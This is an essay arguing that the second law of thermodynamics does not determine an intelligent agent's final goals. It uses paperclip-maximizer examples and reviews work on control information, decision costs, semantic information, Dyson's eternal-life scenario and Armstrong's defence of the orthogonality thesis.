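Position is only a crude measure of what such an agent wants, because the agent presumably cares that the object is shaped like a paperclip. A detailed description of that shape might give the position of a thousand points along the wire, in all three directions, to one part in a million. That takes about 60,000 bits, which is still only a billionth of a billionth of the clip's entropy. If someone straightened the wire and let it cool again, the agent would have one fewer paperclip, but the wire's thermodynamic entropy would be almost exactly what it was before.

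### Order here, disorder elsewhere

Making paperclips from ore does not break the second law, although a box of identical clips looks more orderly than a heap of ore. According to the same tables, the ore that yields one gram of iron has an entropy of about 0.78 joules per kelvin, and the finished metal has only 0.49. But the oxygen leaves as a gas with an entropy of about 2.75 joules per kelvin, so the materials together gain entropy. Smelting still needs free energy because iron and oxygen are strongly bound, and separating them takes more energy than the surroundings can supply as heat.

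Living things also stay orderly by releasing entropy into their surroundings. Schrödinger (1944) argued in *What is Life?* that an organism "feeds upon" negative entropy. He thought that what it gains from food couldn't be the atoms themselves, because one nitrogen atom is as good as another, or energy as such, because an adult's energy content stays about the same from day to day. Everything an organism does produces entropy, and it would drift toward equilibrium, which is death, if it couldn't get rid of this entropy as fast as it made it.

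Physicists objected to the phrase "negative entropy", and Schrödinger added a note to the chapter saying that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing only for them. Franz Simon had pointed out to him that his argument couldn't explain why we have to eat complicated organic compounds and can't live on charcoal or diamond pulp. Schrödinger agreed, and explained that coal, together with the oxygen to burn it, is also highly ordered in the physicist's sense. He conceded that the energy in food matters, partly because a body has to replace the heat it gives off. He called this heat loss essential because it is how the body gets rid of its surplus entropy. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts, which in a room at 300 kelvin adds a third of a joule per kelvin to the entropy of the surroundings every second.

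Schrödinger's account explains why any agent that maintains itself needs a source of free energy, whatever its goals. It applies to a paperclip maximizer as much as to a person or a tapeworm. The sources an agent can use depend on its machinery, so a paperclip maximizer with a furnace could run on coal, as a power station can.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, tries to connect entropy directly with goals. An agent with a goal reaches it from many starting points. A self-driving car, for example, gets to the stadium car park from anywhere in the city and in any traffic, and a single successful trip wouldn't show that it was steering itself. Because many initial states lead to a few final ones, the entropy of whatever the agent steers goes down. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so they can't destroy the record of the initial state, which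 must pass into something outside the observed system, such as a memory, exhaust gas or heat. To keep reaching its goal, an agent needs a steady supply of orderly inputs and a way to remove disorderly waste, which Samengo calls metabolism even when the agent isn't alive.

She then argues in the other direction, that a goal can be ascribed to anything whose entropy falls. Her example is the gas that Maxwell's demon moves into one chamber. An observer who ignored the demon could accurately say that the gas wants to shrink, but one who counted the demon's memory as part of the system would find no fall in entropy and so no goal. Whether the gas has a goal therefore depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. She says we do the same with a plant when we count what grows each spring and leave out the dirt on the ground in autumn.

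On this account, goals are very easy to ascribe. A cup of tea reaches room temperature from many starting temperatures and loses entropy as it cools, so one could say its goal is to reach room temperature. Samengo accepts that even a trivial local decrease in entropy is enough, but adds that observers ascribe purposes only where doing so helps them predict behavior with little effort. "The gas wants to shrink" becomes a worse model if the demon works only some of the time. Samengo's restriction is sensible, but it depends on what is useful to the observer and does not change the entropy balance.

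Some goals also involve raising the entropy of their object. A casino's shuffling machine starts with a new pack in a known order and is meant to leave it in any of 52! possible orders, an increase of about 226 bits. Samengo could reply that the machine limits something else, such as a gambler's chance of guessing the next card. But then the link between goals and falling entropy depends on choosing the right description of the goal beforehand. The machine still needs energy to run its motor, and its waste heat raises the entropy of the room even though the cards have become more disordered too.

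### How much does information help?

An agent that can see what it is doing usually needs less brute force than one that can't. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much less. They compare a controller that acts without looking, which engineers call open-loop control, with one that first measures the system and chooses its action accordingly, called closed-loop or feedback control. Their result is

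ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in the system's entropy with feedback, measured in bits, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without feedback. I is the mutual information, in bits, between the controller's state and the system's initial state. Each bit of information can therefore reduce the entropy by at most one additional bit.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the blind term, ΔH_open, more carefully, as the best result a blind action could achieve from any starting distribution. They do this because a measurement narrows down the states an action has to deal with, and the action may do better on this narrower set than on the original one.

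Their simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. Without reading the bit, the controller can't make it any more predictable. If it reads the bit first, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the bit always ends up as 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, the controller gains 0.53 bits of information, and the entropy falls by the same amount.

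Touchette and Lloyd also consider an object that could be anywhere along an interval. A sensor detects which small cell of the interval contains the object, and the controller shifts the object to the target. With a thousand cells, the measurement yields about ten bits and the uncertainty falls by the same amount. The agent would need the 60 bits calculated above to place a paperclip to one part in 10¹⁸ this way.

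The maximizer could also avoid measuring by using a sloping tray, which brings every clip to the same edge wherever it starts. ΔH_open covers cases like this. The sliding clips turn their energy of motion into heat, and Touchette and Lloyd show that when a controller acts without information about the system, the controller and its environment must gain at least as much entropy as the system loses.

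In some systems, a blind controller has no such option. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so uncertainty about its state increases with every step. If every available action at least doubles that uncertainty, a controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep the system where it is. For continuing control, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the rate at which a controller must use information to the entropy rate of the system's uncontrolled dynamics.

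These results concern uncertainty about whichever variables one chooses to describe, not the thermodynamic entropy in the megawatt budget. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous limit for the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback. In an AI Alignment Forum post on ideas developed with Aram Ebtekar, Daniel C lists the ways an agent can lower a subsystem's entropy without lowering the total. It can release heat into the environment, or let its own memory fill up as Maxwell's demon does. It can also use information it already has about the subsystem to clear the information they share, as Bennett's reversible computer does with a duplicate.

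A paperclip maximizer might use all of these methods. If it remembers where it left a clip, it can collect the clip without searching. The record of the clip's location is then out of date, and if the agent needs that memory for something else, it has to give off heat to clear it.

This accounting doesn't depend on which result the agent wants. The controller that turns every bit into 0 could turn every bit into 1 for the same one bit of information. Putting the clip at either end of the line takes 60 bits. Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system requires the ability to limit its entropy, but that this isn't enough. An engineer also has to specify where the system should end up.

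### Crystals and hurricanes

Many things without goals export entropy, so losing entropy is not a sign of purpose. When a gram of water freezes, it releases 334 joules of heat and loses about 1.22 joules per kelvin of entropy. If the surrounding air is at −10 °C, it gains about 1.27 joules per kelvin, so total entropy rises slightly, as the second law requires. In bits, the water loses about 1.3 × 10²³, roughly two billion trillion times the 60 bits it takes to place a paperclip.

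A hurricane also maintains its structure for days by taking in heat and giving it off at a lower temperature. The heat comes from the sea at about 300 kelvin and leaves near the top of the storm at around 200 kelvin, so by the same formula as before, at most a third of the heat can become work. Saying that a hurricane "tries" to cool the sea gives it only what van Hateren calls an "as if" goal, one that people read into a physical process after seeing how it turned out.

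In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) uses crystals, hurricanes and flames to argue that building order and exporting entropy aren't enough for intelligence. He wants to count only the internal structure that helps a system predict and control things relevant to its survival or its task. In his calculation, an agent sees two random bits in each of eight rounds. One bit determines which action succeeds, and the other is irrelevant. An agent that stores the relevant bit always succeeds, while an agent that stores only the irrelevant one does no better than chance. Djordjevic assigns each agent two erasures per round at the Landauer bound, so each dissipates 16kT ln 2 over the eight rounds.

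The example assumes that both agents dissipate equal heat, since they have the same size of memory and the same number of erasures. Now suppose the goal changes, so that the previously irrelevant bit determines success. The agent that failed before now succeeds every time and the other does no better than chance, but each dissipates as much heat as before. Djordjevic accepts that physics alone does not provide the criterion for success, which he calls a parameter of his framework.

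## Why does a law that every agent obeys not pick out a goal?

When the goal changed in Djordjevic's calculation, the successful agent and the unsuccessful one traded places, and neither gave off any more heat than before. The general argument behind that example has three premises:

1. A final goal ranks possible histories of the world, putting at least some of them above others.
2. The second law holds in practically every history that is physically possible.
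3. A fact that holds in every history on a list can't put one of those histories above another.

It follows that the second law doesn't rank the histories an agent could bring about, so nobody can read a final goal off it.

A history here is a whole course of events, including both how things happen and how they end. A goal's ranking of histories can be rough or incomplete. Someone whose only rule is never to lie still ranks histories, putting those in which she tells no lies above the rest. But a goal that ranked every history equally would give an agent no reason to do one thing rather than another. If a machine's only aim were that the second law should hold, making paperclips, making needles and switching itself off would all satisfy that aim, so the machine would have no basis for choosing among them.

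The word "practically" in the second premise allows for fluctuations. Histories in which total entropy visibly drops are strictly possible, but they could matter to an agent's choice only if the agent could steer toward them, and an agent that could do so reliably would be a working Maxwell's demon.

An agent can even have a goal that conflicts with the second law. Inventors have spent years trying to build perpetual motion machines, even though the law guaranteed that they would fail. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, makes the same point about logic. An agent could set out to disprove modus ponens, the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together imply "B". It would soon realise that this meant showing that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

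The three premises concern what an agent could learn about its goal from the law, but a law could also restrict agents' goals without giving them reasons. If "no agent wants paperclips" were a law of nature, it would hold in every possible history and so would not rank those histories, but it would still rule out a goal. A defender of convergence might argue that the second law shapes agents in this way. To do so, it would have to forbid agents with some goals and permit agents with others, but the ideal paperclip factory and the ideal needle factory both satisfy it.

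### A sign without a rate

The inequality ΔS ≥ 0 rules out a fall in total entropy and leaves everything else open. For the agent with a megawatt of sunlight, it permits any rate of entropy production from zero, in a perfect factory, to 3,160 watts per kelvin, in a machine that only erases bits. A thousand square metres of dark ground would reach the upper figure without any agent, by absorbing the same sunlight and turning it all into heat at 300 kelvin.

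The fact that entropy does not fall doesn't imply, without another premise, that agents will try to raise it as fast as they can. A person's age never falls either, but it doesn't follow that people want to age as fast as possible. Some physicists have proposed that driven matter follows a tendency stronger than the second law, but that proposal needs its own evidence.

The goals people derive from thermodynamics also conflict with each other. Suppose one agent wants to produce as much entropy as it can and another wants to accumulate as much free energy as it can. Neither can both store and dissipate the same joule of free energy, so the first would leave its iron in the rain to rust and the second would keep it dry. Both can claim to be following the second law, because the law holds whichever of them succeeds.

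### The same machine with another target

A robot picks up scattered paperclips and stacks them at the east end of a long, level bench. If the robot and the scattered clips are turned around, it stacks them at the west end instead. The laws of mechanics are the same in every direction, so the robot does the same work, erases the same number of bits and gives off the same heat. The second law must therefore permit stacking the clips at the west end if it permits stacking them at the east end.

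The example is deliberately trivial so that symmetry makes the energy requirements exactly equal. Those for paperclips and stainless steel needles were only close, at 6.6 and 7.0 kilojoules per gram. Such a difference could make one goal take more energy to pursue than another, but the law would still permit both.

Deciding what to do uses resources too. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that sees a predator. If it considered every escape route, the predator would eat it before it had finished. They begin with the work of pressing a single molecule into part of a box, which also reduces uncertainty about where the molecule is. They treat deliberation in the same way, as narrowing many possibilities to fewer. They require the resources used in this narrowing to depend only on probabilities,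 to be greater for less probable results, and to add up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets all three requirements.

In their model, an agent sets the probability p(x) of choosing each option x so as to maximize

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/p₀(x)]

U(x) is the utility of option x, meaning how highly the agent's goal ranks it. The prior, p₀(x), is how likely the agent would be to choose x without thinking. The second sum, called the relative entropy, measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its prior, and β sets how cheap deliberation is. The best probabilities are

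p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best option. When β is zero, it just follows its prior.

Take two options, A and B, with utilities 1 and 0, a prior of one half for each, and β = ln 3. The exponential is then 3 for A and 1 for B, so the agent chooses A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The relative entropy is

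¾ ln (¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ ln (¼ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.13

in natural units, called nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. Dividing by β turns this into a cost of 0.12 in units of utility. The agent expects a utility of 0.75, so it comes out ahead by 0.63. If it chose without thinking, it would expect 0.5 at no cost. Always choosing A would bring a utility of 1 but cost 0.63, leaving only 0.37. The agent puts up with being wrong a quarter of the time because certainty would cost more than it was worth.

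If the utilities are swapped, so that B is worth 1 and A is worth 0, the agent chooses B three times in four, and the choice still takes 0.13 nats. With an even prior, the formula for this quantity is the same as the one for the minimum heat of an unreliable one-bit reset, divided by kT. If a single molecule stored the choice at 300 kelvin, making the choice would take at least 5.4 × 10⁻²² joules, whichever side the agent wanted the molecule on. Ortega and Braun note that a bit stored in the position of a door or a train would take far more energy, which their model represents with a different conversion factor between information and energy.

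The even prior affects this result. The table shows what happens when the agent instead starts with a strong habit of choosing A, again with β = ln 3.

| Utilities of A and B | Prior for A and B | Chooses A | Chooses B | Information cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.13 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 96% | 4% | 0.03 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0.09 |
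| 0, 1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 4% | 96% | 0.03 |

An agent with a habit of choosing A uses three times as much energy to act on a preference for B as on a preference for A, and it still picks A three times out of four. Reversing its habit along with its utilities brings the energy use back to 0.03. The extra energy use therefore comes from a mismatch between the agent's habits and its goal, and the habits come from how it was built or evolved.

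Ortega and Braun also illustrate what an agent gains from the resources it uses. Suppose someone draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and remembers the highest number so far. More draws make a high number more likely, but each new draw helps less than the one before. They show that β plays much the same role as the number of draws. If the urn holds the numbers 1 to 10 in equal proportions and each draw takes 0.02 points off the score, the best plan is to stop after 18 draws, whether the person wants the highest number or the lowest.

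Ortega and Braun also allow β to be negative, which describes an "anti-rational" agent that tends toward the worst option. But β and U enter the choice rule only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every choice unchanged. An agent that wants A but reliably chooses badly therefore behaves exactly like a competent agent that wants B. The relative entropy is the same in both descriptions, so it can't be used to tell which is right.

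Ortega and Braun add utilities as a separate assumption, so none of this is independent evidence that physics leaves goals undetermined. Their three requirements fix the form of the cost without reference to utility, and they then introduce U as a gain or loss that the agent faces. The model does show that one can specify an agent's thermodynamic cost of thinking in full mathematical detail without determining what the agent wants.

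### Physics as a whole, and what an agent can learn from it

The complete laws of physics determine more than the second law does. If they are deterministic, then together with the exact state of the early universe they fix every later event, including which agents exist and what those agents want. If they involve chance, they fix the odds. It would therefore be too strong to say that physics does not determine goals, but the second law alone does not determine them. Similarly, the complete laws and the initial state fix which side of the road the British drive on, but the second law is equally compatible with driving on the left or the right.

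The first premise is compatible with determinism. Only one history can happen in a deterministic world, but an agent ranks histories while it plans, before it knows which one will happen. A chess program on a deterministic computer compares thousands of continuations that nobody will play, and those comparisons help determine its move.

Any very intelligent agent would presumably discover the second law, so all such agents would come to agree about it. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that they would come to agree about goals in the same way. Someone who believes that it won't rain can correct the belief after getting wet, but someone who wants it to rain makes no comparable mistake on a dry day. In Qian's terms, the world supplies a target for beliefs but none for goals, so an agent can learn its beliefs, whereas its goals can change only through control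 or selection.

Qian also derives a "Second Law of Value", in which an agent's growth equals the most it could have achieved minus a loss caused by errors in its model of the world. The loss is never negative and shrinks as the agent learns. But the amount of value depends on the agent's goal, and Qian calls the resemblance to thermodynamics an analogy and says the result doesn't follow from statistical mechanics. The paper has one author and gives no affiliation. Its asymmetry between beliefs and goals is an old idea of David Hume's.

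Some philosophers would reject the asymmetry because they think there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational mind. If they are right, intelligent agents might converge on the same goals, but the moral facts would be the reason. Knowing that entropy doesn't fall would only help the agents act on those facts.

### Is staying in existence a goal?

The second law may give every agent at least one goal, which is to avoid falling apart. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a theory that could support this idea. In their theory, the information in a physical system that means something to the system itself is the information about its surroundings that it needs to go on existing.

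Kolchinsky and Wolpert test whether a correlation carries meaning by scrambling it. If someone swaps many rocks between fields, after a year the rocks are in the same condition as they would have been anyway, so the correlation between rock and field carried no meaning. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm sea under cold air also survive about as well as before, at least for the next hour. But birds that remember where they hid food would probably die if someone moved them to random forests. Their memories carry meaning in this sense because the birds survive less well when their memories don't match the forest.

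To put a number on survival, they use the system's entropy with a minus sign, on the grounds that a living thing occupies a tiny share of the arrangements its atoms could take. The value of information is then

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled), with V = −S

where both terms refer to the same later time. In their simplest model, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, one of which holds food. It knows which one, and that is 2.32 bits of information. It can eat anything in its own place or the next, so it has no need to distinguish between the three middle places, and only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits matter. If someone scrambles all of the information, the agent often fails to eat and drops into a high-entropy state that stands for death. After five steps, its average loss of viability comes to 22.1 bits.

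Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard self-maintenance as an intrinsic goal of an autonomous agent, one that no outside scientist assigns to it. If thermodynamics supplied that goal, it would count against the argument from the three premises. But their theory assumes the goal. They acknowledge that their measure of survival is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". The scientist also chooses where the system ends and its surroundings begin, how long to wait, and which starting conditions to consider. They suggest that someone might make these choices objectively by looking for the boundaries and timescales at which the most meaningful information appears, but they leave that to future work. Even then, the scientist would be looking for systems that are good at staying in existence, because those systems score highest on the measure.

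Their own examples show how much depends on this choice. They describe a mutant bacterium that detects the direction of food and swims the other way. On their measure its information has negative value, because the bacterium would live longer without it. We could equally say that the bacterium is very good at avoiding food. Its behavior is a mistake only if we have already chosen survival as the standard. A guided missile raises the same difficulty, since it uses information about its surroundings with great skill and destroys itself when it succeeds.

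Kolchinsky and Wolpert would presumably answer that a missile has no intrinsic goal, because hitting the target is the goal of the people who launched it. That is a reasonable use of "intrinsic". But if only self-maintenance can count as intrinsic, then the goal comes from the definition rather than from thermodynamics, which supplies only the units.

They offer a better reason for singling out survival, which is that an agent usually has to exist for some time to achieve whatever else it wants. They describe continued existence as a minimal component of nearly all utility functions. That makes survival an instrumental goal, as it is for Bostrom, and it can't reveal an agent's final goal, because a paperclip maximizer and a needle maker would both want to keep running. Their measure of viability doesn't track an agent's identity either, since, as they note, a rhinoceros and a human both have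 low entropy. If someone rewrote a paperclip maximizer to want needles and left its body alone, its viability would hardly change, although the result would be a disaster for its old goal.

As Schrödinger saw, the second law explains why survival takes effort for anything that has to repair itself. But that explanation holds whatever goal an organism repairs itself for, and some things, such as rocks, can last a year without any repair.

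Djordjevic adopts Kolchinsky and Wolpert's idea of meaningful information but leaves the criterion of success open, so it need not be survival. For an artificial system, it might be a task or safety constraint that somebody has specified. He argues that every definition of intelligence, including those that ignore physics, depends on such a choice because somebody has to pick the tasks or rewards.

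The choice affects even his measure of efficiency, which divides the useful information an agent has acquired by the work it dissipated to get it. Physics determines the work dissipated, but the useful information can't be counted without knowing the goal. He also considers a third agent, which stores both of the bits it sees in each round. It dissipates 24kT ln 2 over the eight rounds, compared with 16kT ln 2 for the agent that stores only the relevant bit. When only that bit matters, both agents get one useful bit, so the one that dissipates less is more efficient. If the goal required both bits, the third agent would have two useful bits for its 24kT ln 2 and would be more efficient.

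Djordjevic is the paper's only author and runs a company that develops AI infrastructure tools, and his worked example is very small. Whether or not his proposal is a good definition of intelligence, it matters here only because he set out to define intelligence in thermodynamic terms and found that he had to add the goal separately.

### Possible minds and likely ones

One can read the weak form of the orthogonality thesis as a claim about logical possibility, as Bostrom meant it, or about nomological possibility, meaning compatibility with the actual laws of nature. A paperclip maximizer that was conceivable but physically impossible would have little practical importance.

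Showing that a strange goal is nomologically possible would require checking it against every law of nature, and the argument about the second law checks only one. A process can satisfy the second law and still violate another. If a lone electron turned into light and neutrinos, total entropy could rise, but this is impossible because it would destroy electric charge. There might likewise be an undiscovered law that ties intelligence to motivation. Perhaps nothing can understand other minds well without coming to care about some of them. That law would be surprising, but many real laws would have seemed surprising before anyone had evidence for them.

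Armstrong tries to show directly that strange agents could exist. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to maximize whatever reward signal someone connects to it. No computer could run AIXI, but he asks us to imagine a being with similarly vast resources and some goal G. This being tries to design an agent that could exist in our world and would serve G as well as possible. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, as long as the agent it designs is possible.

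Someone who thinks that no efficient agent could have goal G must hold that this designer would fail, that a wealthy human society would fail even if it worked on the problem for a million years, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong adds that they must also deny that a highly motivated society, counted as an agent itself, could achieve G. This last consequence is the hardest to accept. If a powerful and truthful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people made as many paperclips as possible, they would surely become very good at it.

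As a proof, the designer story is circular. The designer would fail if a law ruled out efficient agents with goal G, and the story doesn't show that there is no such law. Armstrong acknowledges this, saying that the consequences only illustrate how strong the original denial is. The case of the threatened society is more persuasive because it relies on abilities that people are known to have. But the people in it would want paperclips only to stay alive. Armstrong responds that one could combine the threat and the workers into a single system that, as a whole, would pursue paperclips. Whether the system would then have a final goal depends on how one defines a goal. Under his informal definition it would, because the system would produce similar outcomes from very different starting points.

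Armstrong also describes agents for which the thesis is trivially true. If one component of a program scores outcomes and the rest plans to raise the score, a programmer can replace the scoring rule without changing the planner. Many systems, including neural networks and people, have no separate scoring component to replace. For these, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could attach it to an agent of ordinary intelligence with goal G. The agent would ask what each possible action would lead to and take the one that best served G, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to claim that the Oracle would lose its skill at prediction when agents with certain goals asked the questions.

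Convergence would also require every deliberate attempt to prevent it to fail. Designers with goal G would normally want the minds they built to share it, and if they suspected that intelligent minds drift toward some other goal, they would try to stop the drift. Designers do often fail to get what they intend, but as Armstrong points out, careless work could just as easily make the resulting goals more varied as more alike.

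Like Bostrom, Armstrong makes exceptions for some goals. For example, an agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. He also doesn't say he has proved the thesis for agents that people could build. For those he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's final goals could be.

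His arguments concern which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, so they don't support reading that phrase to mean that an intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. The range of possible things is a poor guide to the range of actual ones. A tailor could make a coat with three sleeves, but a shopper shouldn't expect to find many. Most people who build intelligent machines may want machines that care about human beings, and if that is fairly easy to arrange, intelligence and benign goals might usually go together. But simple, inhuman goals might be easier to instil. We can't infer from the possibility of a paperclip maximizer which of these is closer to the truth.

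The second law itself has a definite bearing on likelihood, which is that obeying it leaves the odds where they were. Suppose we are unsure whether some agent wants paperclips or needles, and then we learn that it obeys the second law. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(obeys | wants paperclips) / P(obeys | wants needles)

An agent is practically certain to obey the second law whichever of two goals it has, so learning that it obeys the law doesn't change the odds between them. To change those odds, we would need to learn something that is more probable given one goal than given the other. The agent's training might be such a fact, and so might its energy supply, if one goal took much more energy to pursue than the other.

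## Does the energy budget rule out some goals or make them dearer?

A defender of convergence can fairly object that the second law makes some outcomes impossible, however clever the agent, and makes others require a lot of energy. If intelligent agents abandon goals they can't reach and neglect goals that need more energy than they can spare, the law might push them toward the goals that remain.

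An agent can have a goal that it can't achieve. The histories it ranks highest may be impossible to reach, or may take more energy than it will ever have.

### Outcomes that no agent can bring about

Perpetual motion and a permanent fall in total entropy are both impossible. An agent that wants the total entropy of the universe to be as low as possible can never bring it down, but it can still slow the rise, for example by putting out stars. If the Sun's light eventually becomes heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, each second of sunshine adds about 1.4 × 10²⁶ joules per kelvin to the total.

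Physicists have studied the goal of thinking forever much more closely. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could do this on a finite store of energy in a universe that expands and cools forever. He assumed that a creature would feel no different if all its processes slowed and its surroundings cooled by the same factor. Each moment of experience produces a fixed amount of entropy, so it takes less energy at a lower temperature. A colder creature also has fewer moments per second, so the power it needs is proportional to the square of its temperature.

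Getting rid of the heat is harder. The most heat that a creature's electrons can radiate away falls with the cube of the temperature, so below some point the creature would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The creature sleeps for a growing share of the time while its radiators keep working. Suppose that its temperature T falls with time t as t⁻ᵖ and that the share of time it spends awake falls in proportion to T. Then

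total experience ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt and total energy used ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt

The first integral grows without limit if p is at most ½, and the second stays finite if p is greater than ⅓. If p is between these values, the creature lives forever on a finite store of energy. If p = 0.4 and the creature starts at t = 1, it has used 90% of its energy by t = 100,000 and 99% by t = 10¹⁰. Its total experience grows elevenfold between those two times and continues to grow on the remaining 1%.

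In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman replied that the scheme fails if the universe's expansion is accelerating, as measurements in the late 1990s indicated. If a cosmological constant (a fixed energy density of empty space) drives the acceleration, faint radiation at a constant temperature fills the universe. A creature can't run colder than this radiation without a refrigerator, which uses more free energy than anyone could recover from the radiation's warmth. Each moment of experience then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of moments.

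Krauss and Starkman also argue that endless thought is implausible in any expanding universe. They calculate that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, and they argue that the alarm clock that ends each hibernation must eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A reversible computer would not avoid the problem, because with finite memory it must eventually erase something or repeat itself, and they do not count the "eternal reshuffling of the same data" as life. This wider conclusion is less secure than the one about acceleration, because they leave open exotic possibilities such as moving information into an artificially created baby universe. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* adds that the outcome depends on the nature of dark energy, which is still unknown, although life cannot last forever in most models.

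An agent could want to think forever even if Krauss and Starkman are right that it can't. If it prefers a longer life to a shorter one, it will aim for the longest possible, and they estimate that the available energy could support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years. If it values only an endless life, it will be indifferent between finite ones, but it would have reason to risk everything on a baby universe, however poor the odds.

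Dyson didn't think physics could settle what such beings would want. He held that nobody can calculate the distant future of the universe in detail without including the effects of intelligent life, and that this requires assumptions about its values and purposes.

### A price is not a preference

The energy an action requires can affect whether an agent chooses it, but we can't infer the agent's final goals from energy requirements alone. Similarly, the prices on a menu may affect what a diner orders, but they don't show whether she likes fish.

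Suppose an agent values both paperclips and stainless steel needles, which take at least 6.6 and 7.0 kilojoules per gram to make. If it values a gram of each equally, it will put all its energy into paperclips. If it values needles 10% more, it will make only needles. Thermodynamics sets the switching point at about 6%, but which side the agent is on depends on its values. An agent that cares only about needles will make them however much energy they take, as long as it has enough.

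Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, keeps the two things separate in a proposed account of what organisms do. The organism maximizes

V − βI[s; a] − λI[h; s]

V is the agent's total reward. I[s; a] is the information its senses pass on to its actions, I[h; s] is the information its senses keep about its history, and β and λ set the size of the penalty on each. Marzen justifies the penalty terms partly by thermodynamics but leaves the rewards unspecified, suggesting that an experimenter might give rats sugar or people money.

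Marzen also suggests that reward may be essentially equivalent to energy gathered, and the other two terms to energy spent. But this is an additional claim about living organisms, and the equation would work just as well if the reward were for making paperclips.

### The energy it takes to have a goal

An agent also needs some energy to store its goal. Suppose a full specification of what counts as a paperclip takes one megabyte, or eight million bits. To write it over memory with unknown contents, the agent must give off at least

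8 × 10⁶ × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J

at 300 kelvin. Making a single one-gram paperclip takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ times as much. Real memory is far less efficient, but even at 10⁷kT per bit, the figure for magnetic chips of the mid-2010s, the agent would need only a third of a microjoule. If it worried about errors and rewrote the whole specification every second for a year, it would use less than a microjoule at the Landauer bound.

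A one-megabyte specification of surgical needles takes the same energy to write as any other one-megabyte specification. A longer one takes more, but it would have to be extremely long before the extra energy mattered to an agent that could run a factory.

### Does an odd goal count as useless memory?

Some kinds of memory do carry a thermodynamic penalty. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system in a heat bath while an outside signal pushes on it and changes at random. A molecule in a cell, for example, might respond to changing conditions around it. The system's state holds some information about the signal's present value, and part of that information also helps to predict the next value. Still and colleagues proved that the average work lost when the signal changes is

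W = kT (I_mem − I_pred)

I_mem is the information about the present value and I_pred is the information about the next one, both in nats. The difference, I_mem − I_pred, has been called "useless nostalgia".

Suppose the signal is either high or low, and nine times in ten it keeps its value from one step to the next. A system that copies it almost perfectly holds one bit about the present value but only 0.53 bits about the next. The other 0.47 bits are nostalgia, and the system loses 0.47kT ln 2 of work per step. The loss would be kT ln 2 if the signal were a fresh coin toss each time, and zero if it never changed.

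Szilard's engine helps to explain why. A bit of information about a molecule can yield up to kT ln 2 of work, and so can a bit of correlation between a system and a signal. When the signal changes unpredictably, some of the correlation disappears, along with the work it could have yielded. The system may waste more free energy as it settles afterwards, so nostalgia sets only a minimum for the total waste. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) derives a bound for forecasting machines that agrees with this one in certain limits.

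In this theory, memory means correlation with the outside signal. A goal that stays the same whatever the signal does has no correlation with it, so it adds nothing to I_mem or I_pred, and nothing to the loss. The thermodynamic penalty for useless memory therefore doesn't apply to a fixed goal of making paperclips, however useless that goal may seem.

A goal that the agent learned from its surroundings is a slightly harder case. The agent might want paperclips because it started out in a paperclip factory, and the signals it receives might still depend on which factory it is in. Its goal is then correlated with the present signal. But the agent will almost certainly be in the same factory at the next step, so its goal carries about as much information about the next signal as about the present one, and the difference stays close to zero.

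Some goals do require nostalgic memory. An agent that wants its memory to always match the latest toss of a fair coin must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy per toss, whereas one that wants to match the tide could dissipate much less. This difference comes from what each agent is trying to do.

The theory also assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, which is untrue of any agent that acts on its surroundings. So the result doesn't strictly apply to a working paperclip maximizer, and it can't establish whether that agent's goal takes extra energy to pursue.

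The result does favor prediction. Still and colleagues conclude that any system with memory must predict well to run at the highest possible efficiency. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) calls this a powerful argument for the emergence of predictive agents, provided their environment drives them to be as efficient as possible. A paperclip maximizer would want to predict well anyway, to find ore and avoid breakdowns.

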